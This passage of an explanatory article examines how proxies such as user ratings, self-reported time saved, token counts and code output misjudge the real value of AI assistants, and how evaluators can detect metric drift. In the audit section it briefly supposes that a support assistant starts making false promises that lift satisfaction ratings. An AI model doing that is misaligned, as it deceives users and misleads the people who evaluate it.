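The memory result is less certain. Only 159 people, about half of those invited, answered the follow-up, and the researchers hadn't registered the study in advance. For the first topic, the adjusted odds of recall were about five times as high in the planning group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 21 times, so the gain could be slight or very large.

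The test was also easy, because participants only had to name the topic, and the researchers gave credit even to those who mixed up the two briefs. Someone could remember writing about a four-day week and still be unable to defend the proposal in a meeting. Both groups used AI, so the result doesn't show how much participants would have remembered after writing without it.

Not all the extra effort was useful. Some participants disliked having to specify everything at the start, and others wanted better ways to revise what the AI had written. These complaints could help the designers, but the helpfulness rating combines them with resistance to thinking about the task, so a designer who sees only the rating can't tell which parts of the effort to keep.

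Many participants avoided the effort once they could. On the second brief, 40% pasted at least half of the task reminder or the task description into the chatbot as their prompt, despite the offer of a £20 bonus for each of the best briefs. Previous use of the planning version lowered the share only from 44% to 37%.

### Tutoring and exams without AI

A student who hands in a correct answer may have learned nothing from it. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested this with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. During maths practice, some classes used a standard chat interface to GPT-4. Others used a tutoring version with guidance from teachers, which gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only its books and notes. All then sat an exam without AI.

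The standard version raised practice marks by 48% compared with the control group, and the tutoring version raised them by 127%. But on the exam, students who used the standard version scored 17% lower than the control group, and those who used the tutoring version scored about the same.

Practice marks correctly ranked the tutoring version above the standard one, but they were wrong about whether the standard version was better than no AI. A school could have used them to choose between the two versions, but they would have misled a school deciding whether to buy either.

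Students' own impressions were too favourable as well. Users of the standard version didn't think they had learned less than the others, and users of the tutoring version thought they had done better on the exam than they had. Student ratings at the US Air Force Academy were misleading in a similar way, but the problem showed up only in later courses. In the Turkish experiment, it showed up in an exam that students took without the AI soon after practice.

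Students can underestimate how much they learn when learning feels difficult. Kewenig and colleagues cite Deslauriers and colleagues (2019), who compared lectures with classes in which students worked actively on problems. Students learned more in the active classes but felt that they had learned less. A tutor that makes pupils solve problems for themselves may therefore get lower ratings because of the effort that helps them learn.

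### Newer trials and the role of effort

In their review of newer research, Kewenig and colleagues report that large field studies of students mostly match Bastani's result. AI help tended to improve students' performance while they had it and to impair their performance once it was gone. Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that students who handed whole tasks to AI lost conceptual understanding, while some ways of using AI to support their own work preserved it.

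In another experiment in the review, students who had to produce their own ideas before consulting a language model did no better at first, but made the largest gains on a later task without AI. A survey or test at the end of the first session would not have shown this benefit.

Effort isn't a reliable measure of learning, though. In a study of cover letters, participants practised with an AI tool that showed them good examples. They put in less effort during practice but later wrote better letters unaided than people who had searched the web or received personal feedback from human editors. The examples may have taught them what a good letter looks like, which they might not have learned by struggling alone. Making every assistant more demanding would therefore make some of them worse.

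Not every study finds an effect. Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared courses with more and less exposure to AI at a large American university. They found no significant effect of ChatGPT's arrival on grades and no difference in how well students said they understood the material. But grades can include work done with AI, and students can misjudge their own understanding, as the Turkish students did, so neither measure rules out a loss of unaided skill.

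In a review of meta-analyses of AI and learning, Bartoš and colleagues (2026) found publication bias and large differences in method. Kewenig and colleagues conclude that it is too early for an overall verdict.

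## AI assistants at work: time saved and usage counts

Employers who buy AI assistants want to know whether their staff do more or better work. This is hard to observe in an office, so most employers ask staff how much time the assistant saves, measure how much they use it, or count what they produce, such as lines of code. Organisations tend to call all three proxies "productivity", although staff can use an assistant all day without saving time, and may not produce anything useful in the time they do save.

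### Developers who felt faster

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, checked the first of these proxies in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

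Earlier field experiments counted lines of code, commits (saved sets of changes) or pull requests (changes submitted for review), and found increases of 14% to 51%. But AI can raise these counts by making code wordier or by leading developers to split one job into several. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by defining the tasks first and measuring how long each one took. The developers completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025.

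| | Effect of AI on task time | What it implies for a 60-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 min |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 min |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 min |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 min |
| Measured effect | +19% | 71 min |

After the study, the developers believed that AI had reduced their working time by a fifth, but it had increased it by about that much. They were generally decent judges of their work, since their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times.

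The measured times also came from the developers' own reports, which the researchers partly checked against screen recordings. But reporting how long a task took is much easier than estimating how much time AI saved, because the estimate requires a developer to imagine doing the same task without AI. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which might explain why the work felt quicker. The researchers found no clear evidence that the lower effort contributed to the slowdown.

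Counting lines of code would have been wrong in the same direction, showing a large gain even though tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed. Developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour of work when AI was allowed, which, given the longer task times, is roughly 24% more per hour actually worked. Some of the extra code may have been useful.

The slowdown is less certain than the developers' misjudgement of it. Its confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, and the setting was unfavourable to AI. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the developers knew them so well that an assistant had little to add. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code.

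### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that can work unsupervised for some time. In February, METR (2026) published results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial (confidence interval: a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by an estimated 4% for the 47 new developers (a 15% cut to a 9% increase).

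METR thinks these estimates are probably too low. More developers than before refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but two hours with it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away more people.

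This is a form of selective response in which tasks are missing instead of ratings. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 5 hours each by hand and 4.8 with AI, and two take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total time for all ten from 80 hours to 42.4, or by 47%. If the developer submits only the first eight to the trial, the measured saving is 4%.

The first trial may have had a milder form of this problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant writes that he withheld tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 2025 slowdown would then be too high an estimate for his work as a whole, though this doesn't affect the comparison on the tasks he submitted.

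Newer agents also made task times hard to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran and then struggled to say how long the first task had taken. Some developers failed to finish the tasks they were required to complete without AI, and one finished none of them.

The 19% slowdown no longer describes current tools. METR believes that developers were probably working faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, and models have improved since then. The size of the gain is unclear. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) adjusts for differences between tasks and developers, and estimates a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions chosen to favour a high figure. The developers' own estimates from 2025 were still wrong by almost 40 percentage points, and it isn't safe to assume that people have become better at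 estimating since.

### Faster work and more valuable work

Even an accurate figure for time saved can overstate the benefit, because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three differently worded questions about the value of their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times the value without AI.

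A hypothetical working day shows how gains in speed and value can differ. With AI, a researcher spends 4 hours on a report that would have taken 6 without it, and 4 hours on an interactive chart that would have taken 18. She does 24 hours of work in 8, so she is three times as fast. But she would never have spent 18 hours on the chart without AI. If the chart is worth only 4 hours of her ordinary work, her day is worth 10 ordinary hours instead of 8. The same problem may apply to the developer who held back his 20-hour tasks, since he might never have done them by hand.

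The value figures are also self-reported, and METR doubts them. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could see public work from two of the seven and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample was far from random. For future surveys, METR suggests asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the value of the work more realistically than the people doing it.

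### Minutes saved in the British civil service

The best-known figures for time saved in office work come from government trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covered 20,000 British government employees in 12 organisations from October to December 2024. It reported an average saving of 26 minutes a day, which it converted into 13 working days a year.

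The 26 minutes came from a survey near the end of the trial. Staff chose a range for the time they saved each day, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour", and the analysts averaged the midpoints, counting the top range as 60 minutes. The trial did not time any work or include a comparison group. The report cautions that the savings are self-reported and that other evidence is needed to establish their real impact. Ministers, however, told MPs that the experiment had used a "robust methodology" (UK Parliament, 2025).

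The 7,115 people who answered also used Copilot more than other licence holders. Only 2% of them had never used it, while Microsoft's usage data show that about a fifth of all licence holders didn't use it in a typical 30-day period. If that fifth saved no time and everyone else saved 26 minutes, the average across all licence holders would be about 21 minutes.

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (January 2026) improved on this design by surveying 2,535 staff without licences as well as 1,716 with them. After adjusting for job, grade and enthusiasm for AI, it estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day. This seems to be an average over eight tasks rather than a total for the day, since the department reports savings of 26 minutes on searching for information and 25 on writing emails. It therefore probably doesn't measure the same thing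 as the earlier study's 26 minutes. The evaluation still relied on staff's own answers, with no measurements from before the trial, and licences went to volunteers and people their colleagues had nominated.

### Unused drafts and worse slides

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) examined what people did with Copilot's output. The department had 1,000 licences, and 300 holders kept usable diaries for a week. For every task, they recorded how long it took with Copilot, how long they guessed it would have taken without it, whether they used the output, and whether they would have done the task without a licence.

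The analysts counted the time spent on a task as a loss if users discarded the output or did the task only because they had Copilot. This reduced the saving for data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and changed generating images from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of 0.5. The average saving, weighted by how often people reported each type of task, fell from roughly an hour to less than half an hour, excluding proofreading, for which the department gives no unadjusted figure. The adjustment may go too far, because a task that someone does only because they have Copilot can still be worth doing, but most surveys of time saved make no adjustment.

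The department also watched six Copilot users and five colleagues without Copilot perform set tasks. An analyst then scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with / without | Quality with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 |
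| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 |

With so few people, differences in skill could explain any of these results, and the department treats them only as a supplement to the diaries. They still illustrate what a survey of time saved can miss. Copilot users made their slides almost eight minutes faster, but the slides were much less accurate. In Excel, Copilot users were slower and did worse, although diary participants had reported saving time.

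Of the diary-keepers, 72% were satisfied or very satisfied with Copilot. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had improved productivity, and the colleagues without Copilot whom it interviewed hadn't noticed any improvement. This doesn't show that productivity stayed the same, because measuring it wasn't a main aim of the evaluation and only six such colleagues took part. Staff spent some of the saved time on policy work and some on training or a lunchtime walk, which may be good for them but won't appear in the department's output.

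### Expectations and managers in Australia

The Australian Centre for Evaluation (2025) studied 218 staff at the federal Treasury during a 14-week Copilot trial in 2024. It surveyed staff before and after they used Copilot, and surveyed their managers too. Beforehand, 75% of staff expected Copilot to help with some of their work, according to TechFinitive's *Microsoft 365 Copilot trial isn’t treasured by Australian government*. Afterwards, 59% said it was of little or no use to them. IDM's *Treasury Copilot Trial Reveals Mixed Results* reports that only about a quarter used it frequently by the end.

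A survey taken only at the end can't show this disappointment. But asking people twice doesn't make their estimates of time saved more accurate, as figures from the wider government trial show. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Productivity*, a chapter of that trial's evaluation, lists average daily savings of 1.1 hours on summarising, 1.0 on first drafts, 0.9 on meeting minutes and smaller amounts on other tasks. Together these come to more than five hours a day. The agency says its figures are probably an upper bound because they assume staff do every task every day.

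About 65% of managers in that trial reported a positive effect on their teams' efficiency and quality. Managers see finished work such as briefings, so they have some evidence that people estimating their own time savings lack. But their answers are still opinions, and many of them had Copilot themselves.

Deciding whether to buy licences may not require a precise figure for time saved. Treasury estimated that a licence for a mid-level employee would pay for itself if it freed 13 minutes a week for more valuable work, according to iTnews' *Treasury M365 Copilot review estimates 13-minute efficiency gain*. British staff reported saving 130 minutes over a five-day week, ten times as much. Even if they exaggerated fivefold, a licence at a similar price could be worth buying, provided that they spent the time on more valuable work. Most of these surveys collected the least evidence on how staff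 used the time they saved.

### Code written and software released

Software developers leave detailed records of their work, so researchers can follow a gain from the first line of code to the finished program. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) did this for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, by combining public activity with Microsoft's records of who had started using which AI tool. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers in the adopter's own period would have been using AI privately.

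The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three.

| Measure | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

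A company could report that AI had raised its developers' output by 1,630%, 180% or 30%, depending on the stage of work at which it measured output. Of these measures, releases are the closest to what a customer receives, since a release is a packaged version of the software that people can install.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. In their model, each stage combines what the previous stage produced, X, with human effort, H. With their estimate of how easily one can replace the other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25), the standard formula is:

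$$Y = \left(aX^{-3} + (1-a)H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Y is the stage's output and *a* is the weight on X. If the weights are equal and human effort stays at 1, doubling X raises Y by 21%. Increasing X tenfold raises Y by about 26%, and even an unlimited supply of code wouldn't raise it further. The equal weights are invented for this example, but any weight on X below 1 gives a ceiling of this kind.

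The commit count has drifted as a measure of releases. Commits rose by a factor of 2.8 and releases by a factor of 1.3, so there are now about 2.2 times as many commits per release. A manager who estimated releases from the old ratio would expect more than twice as many as there are. This can happen without anyone inflating the count if code becomes easier to produce.

More releases don't guarantee more use either. The researchers tracked new applications in the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new applications generally grew from mid-2025, though hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new applications in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, didn't rise in any of the four. A growing share didn't attract even a small audience. The extra applications may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them,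 and the researchers can't tell which from the data.

Use is an imperfect outcome because an application can be valuable even if only a handful of people use it. The study also leaves out software that companies build for themselves, which may account for much of the benefit. Developers choose when to adopt a tool, and may do so just as they start a busy project. That timing is a less likely explanation for the pattern because Demirer and colleagues matched adopters and controls on the previous 12 weeks of activity and found no similar effect for tools without AI.

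### Pull requests under a company mandate

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) is a study of one company under a "2x mandate", a target for its developers' output. AI came to write about 90% of pull requests, and the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, so the company well exceeded its target by this measure.

The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to deal with. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. These changes imply a ninefold increase in pull requests with no human review, from 11 to 99 for every 100 pull requests at the start.

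The company merged AI-written pull requests as often as others, although they were larger, which is some evidence that the code was acceptable. But the merge rate also depends on how strictly a company reviews changes, and late in the period this company let AI review and approve some changes automatically. If its standards loosened, the merge rate could have stayed constant while quality fell. AI-written changes also received about 9% more comments from human reviewers and took 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, so extra review work offset part of the time saved in writing them.

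### Staff ranked by tokens

Some companies counted how much AI their staff used, measured in tokens, the small chunks of text or data that a language model processes. Companies typically pay by the token, so ranking employees by tokens is close to ranking them by cost. An employee who solves a problem with one good question ranks below a colleague who leaves an agent running all night.

A Meta employee independently built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" (Munis, 2026). It covered more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Total consumption passed 60 trillion tokens in one 30-day period, or about 700 million per employee, according to a May article in Fortune (2026). The leaderboard came down after the press reported on it.

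Amazon told its employees that token counts wouldn't affect their performance reviews. Several told the Financial Times that they thought managers were watching anyway, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools. Some employees had agents do unnecessary work to increase their token consumption, according to Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026). Unlike the "corrected" response times of English ambulance services, these counts were accurate, but they included tokens used for this unnecessary work.

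Companies scrapped their internal tracking after staff ran useless tasks, according to a July article in Fortune (2026). The article also reports that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president at Amazon, told employees, "Please don’t use AI just for the sake of using AI." Uber had spent its whole AI budget for 2026 within months.

These accounts rely largely on anonymous employees, and none shows how many people inflated their counts or what share of their tokens they wasted. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, considers the reaction to Meta and Uber overblown and blames poor incentives that it didn't find at other organisations. It reports that companies now commonly set token budgets, from $250 to tens of thousands of dollars a month. Some employees have shifted work to a Copilot subscription to make their allowance last. The token count was a poor measure of how useful AI is to staff when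 they had a reason to inflate it, and it remains one now that they have a reason to make it look low.

Even without a leaderboard, heavier use doesn't necessarily mean a larger benefit. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that, in data to the end of 2024, less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced programmers for 27%. Yet only the experienced programmers became measurably more productive. Here too, though, the researchers measured productivity by code contributions, which AI can inflate.

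### When a usage count answers the question

There is a reasonable argument for encouraging staff to use AI. An assistant that nobody opens can't help anyone, and one defender of the practice told Fortune that most employees won't change how they work without some incentive. Early in a rollout, an employer may only need to know whether people are using the tool, in which case a usage count is close to the outcome itself.

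Usage counts can reveal problems that a satisfaction survey of users would miss. At CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, some staff forgot Copilot was there because it was so inconspicuous in the programs they used, according to iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial unsettled by usage metrics and unmet expectations*. Others had no time for training, and staff with more training used Copilot more. Keen users may also seek out more training, so this doesn't prove that training increases use, but training is inexpensive for an employer to try.

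Usage data also helps evaluators interpret a disappointing result. At the Department for Business and Trade, about 30% of licence holders used Copilot on an average working day. If each of them saved half an hour that day, the average saving across all licences would be nine minutes, which could easily be too small to detect among other influences on the department's output. An evaluator who saw only that output hadn't changed might conclude that Copilot didn't work, even though most licence holders hadn't used it that day.

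Adoption figures depend heavily on how a user is defined. The Government Digital Service counted anyone who had used Copilot at least once in the past 30 days and reported adoption of about 80%. The Department for Business and Trade found that 64% used it in an average week. Both figures cover the same product and the same months. Either one is a poor measure of how much people relied on Copilot, since the department's licence holders averaged 1.14 actions per working day.

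The number of people who have used an AI assistant at least once is harder to inflate than the number of tokens used, because each person is counted once, even if they run an agent all night. This count is useful in the first months of a rollout, when the main worry is that people aren't using the tool. After that, an employer deciding whether the licences are worth renewing has to check the work itself. The count doesn't show whether early use predicts better work later.

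## How to detect that a metric has drifted

Most of the studies so far compared a proxy with an outcome only once. To detect drift, an evaluator has to repeat the comparison and then find out whether any change came from the assistant, from who leaves ratings or from how people use the scale. Each test below covers only part of this.

### Auditing the outcome every quarter

An audit sample is a random subset of cases in which someone checks the actual outcome. The refund shop would use it to compare the failure rate in conversations where the user was satisfied with the failure rate in all conversations. It would repeat the audit every quarter under the same rules.

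Suppose the satisfied-but-failed rate is 18% in one quarter and 25% in the next. To judge whether the rise could be chance, the shop divides it by its standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}$$

Here *p̄* is the average of the two rates, 21.5%, and the *n*s are the numbers of satisfied conversations audited in each quarter. With 400 per quarter, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points, so the 7-point rise is about 2.4 standard errors. Chance would produce a difference that large less than 2% of the time. With 100 per quarter, the same rise is 1.2 standard errors. Chance would produce that more than a fifth of the time, so the shop would probably dismiss it.

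If the true rate rises from 18% to 25% between quarters, even an audit of 400 checks per quarter finds a statistically significant rise only about two thirds of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 540 checks per quarter. A small team could pool four quarters of 100 checks each, but would then need two years of audits to compare one year with the next. Estimates that combine easily collected scores with audit results can reduce the number of checks needed.

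A higher satisfied-but-failed rate doesn't necessarily mean that users have started rating differently. Assistant A, from the earlier example with two assistants, could go from 18% to 25% in two ways:

| | Before | More failures | Failed users easier to please |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, all conversations | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Satisfied when the problem was solved | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Satisfied when the task failed | 40% | 40% | 62% |
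| Satisfaction rate | 68% | 64% | 75% |
| Satisfied-but-failed rate | 18% | 25% | 25% |

In the middle column, the assistant has become worse, and the satisfaction rate correctly falls. In the last column, the assistant solves as many problems as before, but the satisfaction rate rises by seven points. A thumbs up is weaker evidence of a refund in both columns, but the rating would mislead a manager about the direction of change only in the last. The audit has to include dissatisfied users as well to distinguish the two cases.

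An audit can't show why ratings rose among users the assistant failed to help. The assistant may have started making false promises, or the unhappiest users may have stopped leaving ratings. An audit also requires an outcome that someone can look up, which is possible for a refund but rarely for advice about a quarrel.

### Comparing volunteers with a random sample

Few people rate a chatbot unless asked. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers nine weeks in which 372 users had about 6,300 conversations with a coding assistant called Cider Chat. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) gives figures for Meta's public chatbot BlenderBot, and *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020) gives figures for the chatbots in a 2017 competition on Amazon's Echo speakers.

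| | Answers rated | Conversations with a rating |
|---|---|---|
| Echo chatbots, 2017 | | under 50% |
| BlenderBot, 2022 | about 5% | 19% |
| Cider Chat, 2025 | 0.6% | 2% |

These products differ too much for the table to show a trend. But when only 2% of conversations have a rating, a small change in who responds can change the average a lot. Suppose a shop has 10,000 conversations a month, 70% of its users are satisfied, and 2% of both satisfied and dissatisfied users leave a rating. It collects 140 thumbs up and 60 thumbs down, a satisfaction rate of 70%. The shop then makes the chat window easier to close, and half of the dissatisfied users who would have left a rating close it without rating. With 140 thumbs up and 30 thumbs down, the satisfaction rate rises to 82%, although users are no more satisfied than before. The total falls from 200 ratings to 170, which could easily be mistaken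 for normal variation.

The shop can detect this by asking users in a random sample of conversations for a rating and comparing their answers with the volunteers' over the same weeks. If the volunteers' average is 12 points above the sample's in every quarter, the volunteers are unrepresentative but stable. If the difference grows from 2 points to 12, the volunteers' average has drifted.

Some of the invited users will ignore the request. If 60% answer and 75% of those are satisfied, the true share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 45% to 85%, depending on the people who didn't answer. As a check that doesn't need their cooperation, the shop can use the audit to compare the failure rates of rated and unrated conversations. Neither check helps when users don't know that the task failed, because even users in a representative sample can believe a false promise.

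Evaluators can also look for praise and complaints in what users type. In Cider Chat, this could cover the roughly 67% of conversations with more than one user message. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found such feedback in 454 of 1,000 multi-turn conversations in one public collection and 485 of 1,000 in another. But this source is selective too. In the first collection, conversations with feedback averaged 5.5 turns, compared with 2 overall, so people who left after one answer, pleased or not, were mostly missing. Typed feedback may also measure something different from ratings. Users' ratings of the Echo chatbots did not correlate with the sentiment they had expressed during the conversation.

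### Reading time and clicks on AI search summaries

Clicks and reading time are available for nearly every user, so it is tempting to use them in place of ratings. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, tested how well these measures track satisfaction with the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. The researchers, from Renmin University of China and the search company Baidu, used 6,589 real searches in which users rated the summary from 1 to 5 in a pop-up, and 554 searches from a laboratory study of 31 people.

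Search engineers have long treated more than 30 seconds on a page as a sign that the user found it useful. Once a search engine shows a summary above the results, a long visit may instead mean that the summary left something out, or that it was good enough to make the user curious about a related topic. If a company kept the 30-second rule after adding summaries, its metric could therefore drift even if its users hadn't changed.

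The table gives the correlation between several predictors and users' stated satisfaction. The figures for real searches come from 1,318 searches held back for testing.

| Predictor | Real searches | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule based on reading time | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Fixed rule based on clicks and rewritten queries | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Best automatic score of the summary's quality | 0.32 | 0.29 |
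| Best conventional model using behaviour and quality | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Wang and colleagues' language model | 0.46 | 0.41 |

The last method uses a language model to interpret each action in light of the query, the summary and the pages the user saw. When the researchers withheld the behavioural data from an untrained version, its correlation with satisfaction fell from 0.41 to 0.35 on real searches and from 0.41 to 0.29 in the laboratory. The behavioural data therefore adds information, but even a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in satisfaction.

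One user searched for a conference poster layout, had the summary on screen for 42.6 seconds and then searched for a two-column poster and colour scheme. A less-trained version of the model inferred from the long viewing time that the summary was comprehensive, and from the second search that it had missed what the user wanted. The user's complaint was that the summary was too long.

The study checks one proxy against another. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether satisfied users got correct information. The ratings from real searches also cover only people who answered the pop-up. A company could use a similar test to check whether its behavioural signals still track satisfaction, but it would need an audit to check whether they track success.

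### Rising stars in online marketplaces

If the average rating rises and the same kinds of people are responding, either the service has improved or people have become more lenient. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, separated these two explanations in a large online market where employers hire freelancers for work such as programming and data entry. The share of jobs with a perfect five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years.

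Researchers studying a freelancing platform looked for a second measure of satisfaction that raters had less reason to inflate. For a time, the platform also asked employers for private feedback, which it promised not to show to freelancers or other employers. Over nine months, the average private score fell while the average public score for the same jobs rose slightly. Employers were apparently becoming less satisfied but more lenient in public. Of those who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28.4% gave more than four stars publicly.

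Private feedback covered only a short period, so the researchers also used the written reviews. They trained a model on early reviews to predict the number of stars from the text, then applied the same model to later reviews. The calculation is simple:

| | Average stars |
|---|---|
| Actual ratings, start of 2006 | 3.96 |
| Actual ratings, start of 2016 | 4.86 |
| Ratings predicted from the text, start of 2016 | 4.25 |

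Ratings rose by 0.90 stars, but by the early standard, employers' written reviews from 2016 would have earned only 4.25 stars. The remaining 0.61 stars, about 68% of the rise, is inflation. Comparing identical phrases provides a check that doesn't depend on the model. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

The 68% estimate is probably too low, because the language of reviews can inflate as well. The estimate also depends on reviewers not having changed in a way that biases the model, though Filippas and colleagues looked for such a change and found no evidence of one. In the abstract of their paper, published in 2022, they attributed "much of" the increase to inflation. They found rising ratings in all five marketplaces for which they had data, but estimated the inflation in only one.

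The private scores were useful only while they had no consequences. In March 2015, the platform began showing freelancers' average private scores to employers, in batches so that nobody could tell who had given which score. The scores started rising immediately, while the sentiment of the written reviews changed little. Filippas and colleagues conclude that many employers simply didn't want to hurt a freelancer's prospects. An AI company that keeps a second measure as a check should therefore not make it a target.

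Users have less reason to spare a chatbot's feelings, so inflation of this kind is probably weaker for AI assistants. Standards can also become stricter, as they did among Chatbot Arena's voters. The text test works in both cases if the company keeps an old model unchanged and applies it to new comments.

### Anchoring vignettes

An anchoring vignette is a short description of a fixed situation that people rate on the same scale as their own experience. The political scientist Gary King and colleagues introduced the method in 2004 to compare surveys from different countries. Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than Mexican respondents did, but they also gave higher ratings to the people in the vignettes. After the researchers adjusted for this, the Mexican respondents ranked higher.

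The refund shop could write three fictional conversations: one in which the money arrives the next day, one in which it arrives after three reminders, and one in which it never comes. Each quarter, a random sample of customers would rate these conversations as well as their own. Suppose the average rating of customers' own conversations rises from 4.0 to 4.3. If the ratings of all three fictional conversations also rise by 0.3, the increase is not evidence that the service has improved. If those ratings stay the same, customers think the service has improved, judging by the same standard as before.

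The method works only if people judge the vignettes by the same standard as their own case and understand them the same way from year to year. Either condition can fail. For example, a customer may judge her own late refund more harshly than a stranger's. The vignettes also state whether the money arrived, which a customer often doesn't know about her own case when she rates it. The method can therefore correct for changing standards but not for missing information.

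### Prentice's criteria for a surrogate

In 1989, the American biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed formal conditions for relying on surrogate endpoints, such as laboratory values, in drug trials. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a study of multiple sclerosis, lists the four that researchers commonly test. For an A/B test of a new refund assistant, they would be:

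1. The new version significantly increases correct refunds.
2. It significantly raises the satisfaction rating.
3. Ratings and correct refunds are correlated.
4. Once we know the rating, knowing which version the customer used tells us nothing more about whether she got the right refund.

The fourth condition is the demanding one. With Y for the outcome, S for the surrogate and Z for the version, it is:

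$$P(Y \mid S, Z) = P(Y \mid S)$$

Assistants A and B from the earlier example fail this test. The task had failed for 18% of A's satisfied users and 35% of B's, so a thumbs up is weaker evidence of success for B than for A. Among dissatisfied users, the failure rates were almost the same, at 56% and 57%. The shop could therefore trace the problem to B's satisfied users and read some of their conversations.

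Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. A small trial may have too little data to find a significant difference between versions. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* also points out that a surrogate can meet all the criteria without a causal link between the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome, for example when something else influences both.

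The standard is also very high. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it "probably unrealistic", and the reporting guidelines *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describe the criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice. A rating that slightly fails the fourth condition may still be good enough to choose between very different assistants.

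Technology companies often use a surrogate index, a model that predicts a long-term outcome from several short-term measures. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) sets out two assumptions behind it. Surrogacy means that the relation between the short-term measures and the outcome is the same for users with and without the new version. Comparability means that this relation is the same in the current experiment as in the data that trained the model, so drift over time violates it.

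If no outcomes from the current experiment have arrived, the company has to assume comparability without testing it. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) distinguishes this situation from one in which outcomes are available for part of the sample. With those partial outcomes, a shop could compare its predictions with its first customers' refunds and perhaps notice drift before the experiment ends.

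### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate measure that correlates with the outcome and still make the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes the best-known example. Patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die of heart disease, and regulators approved a drug because it reduced irregular heartbeats. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

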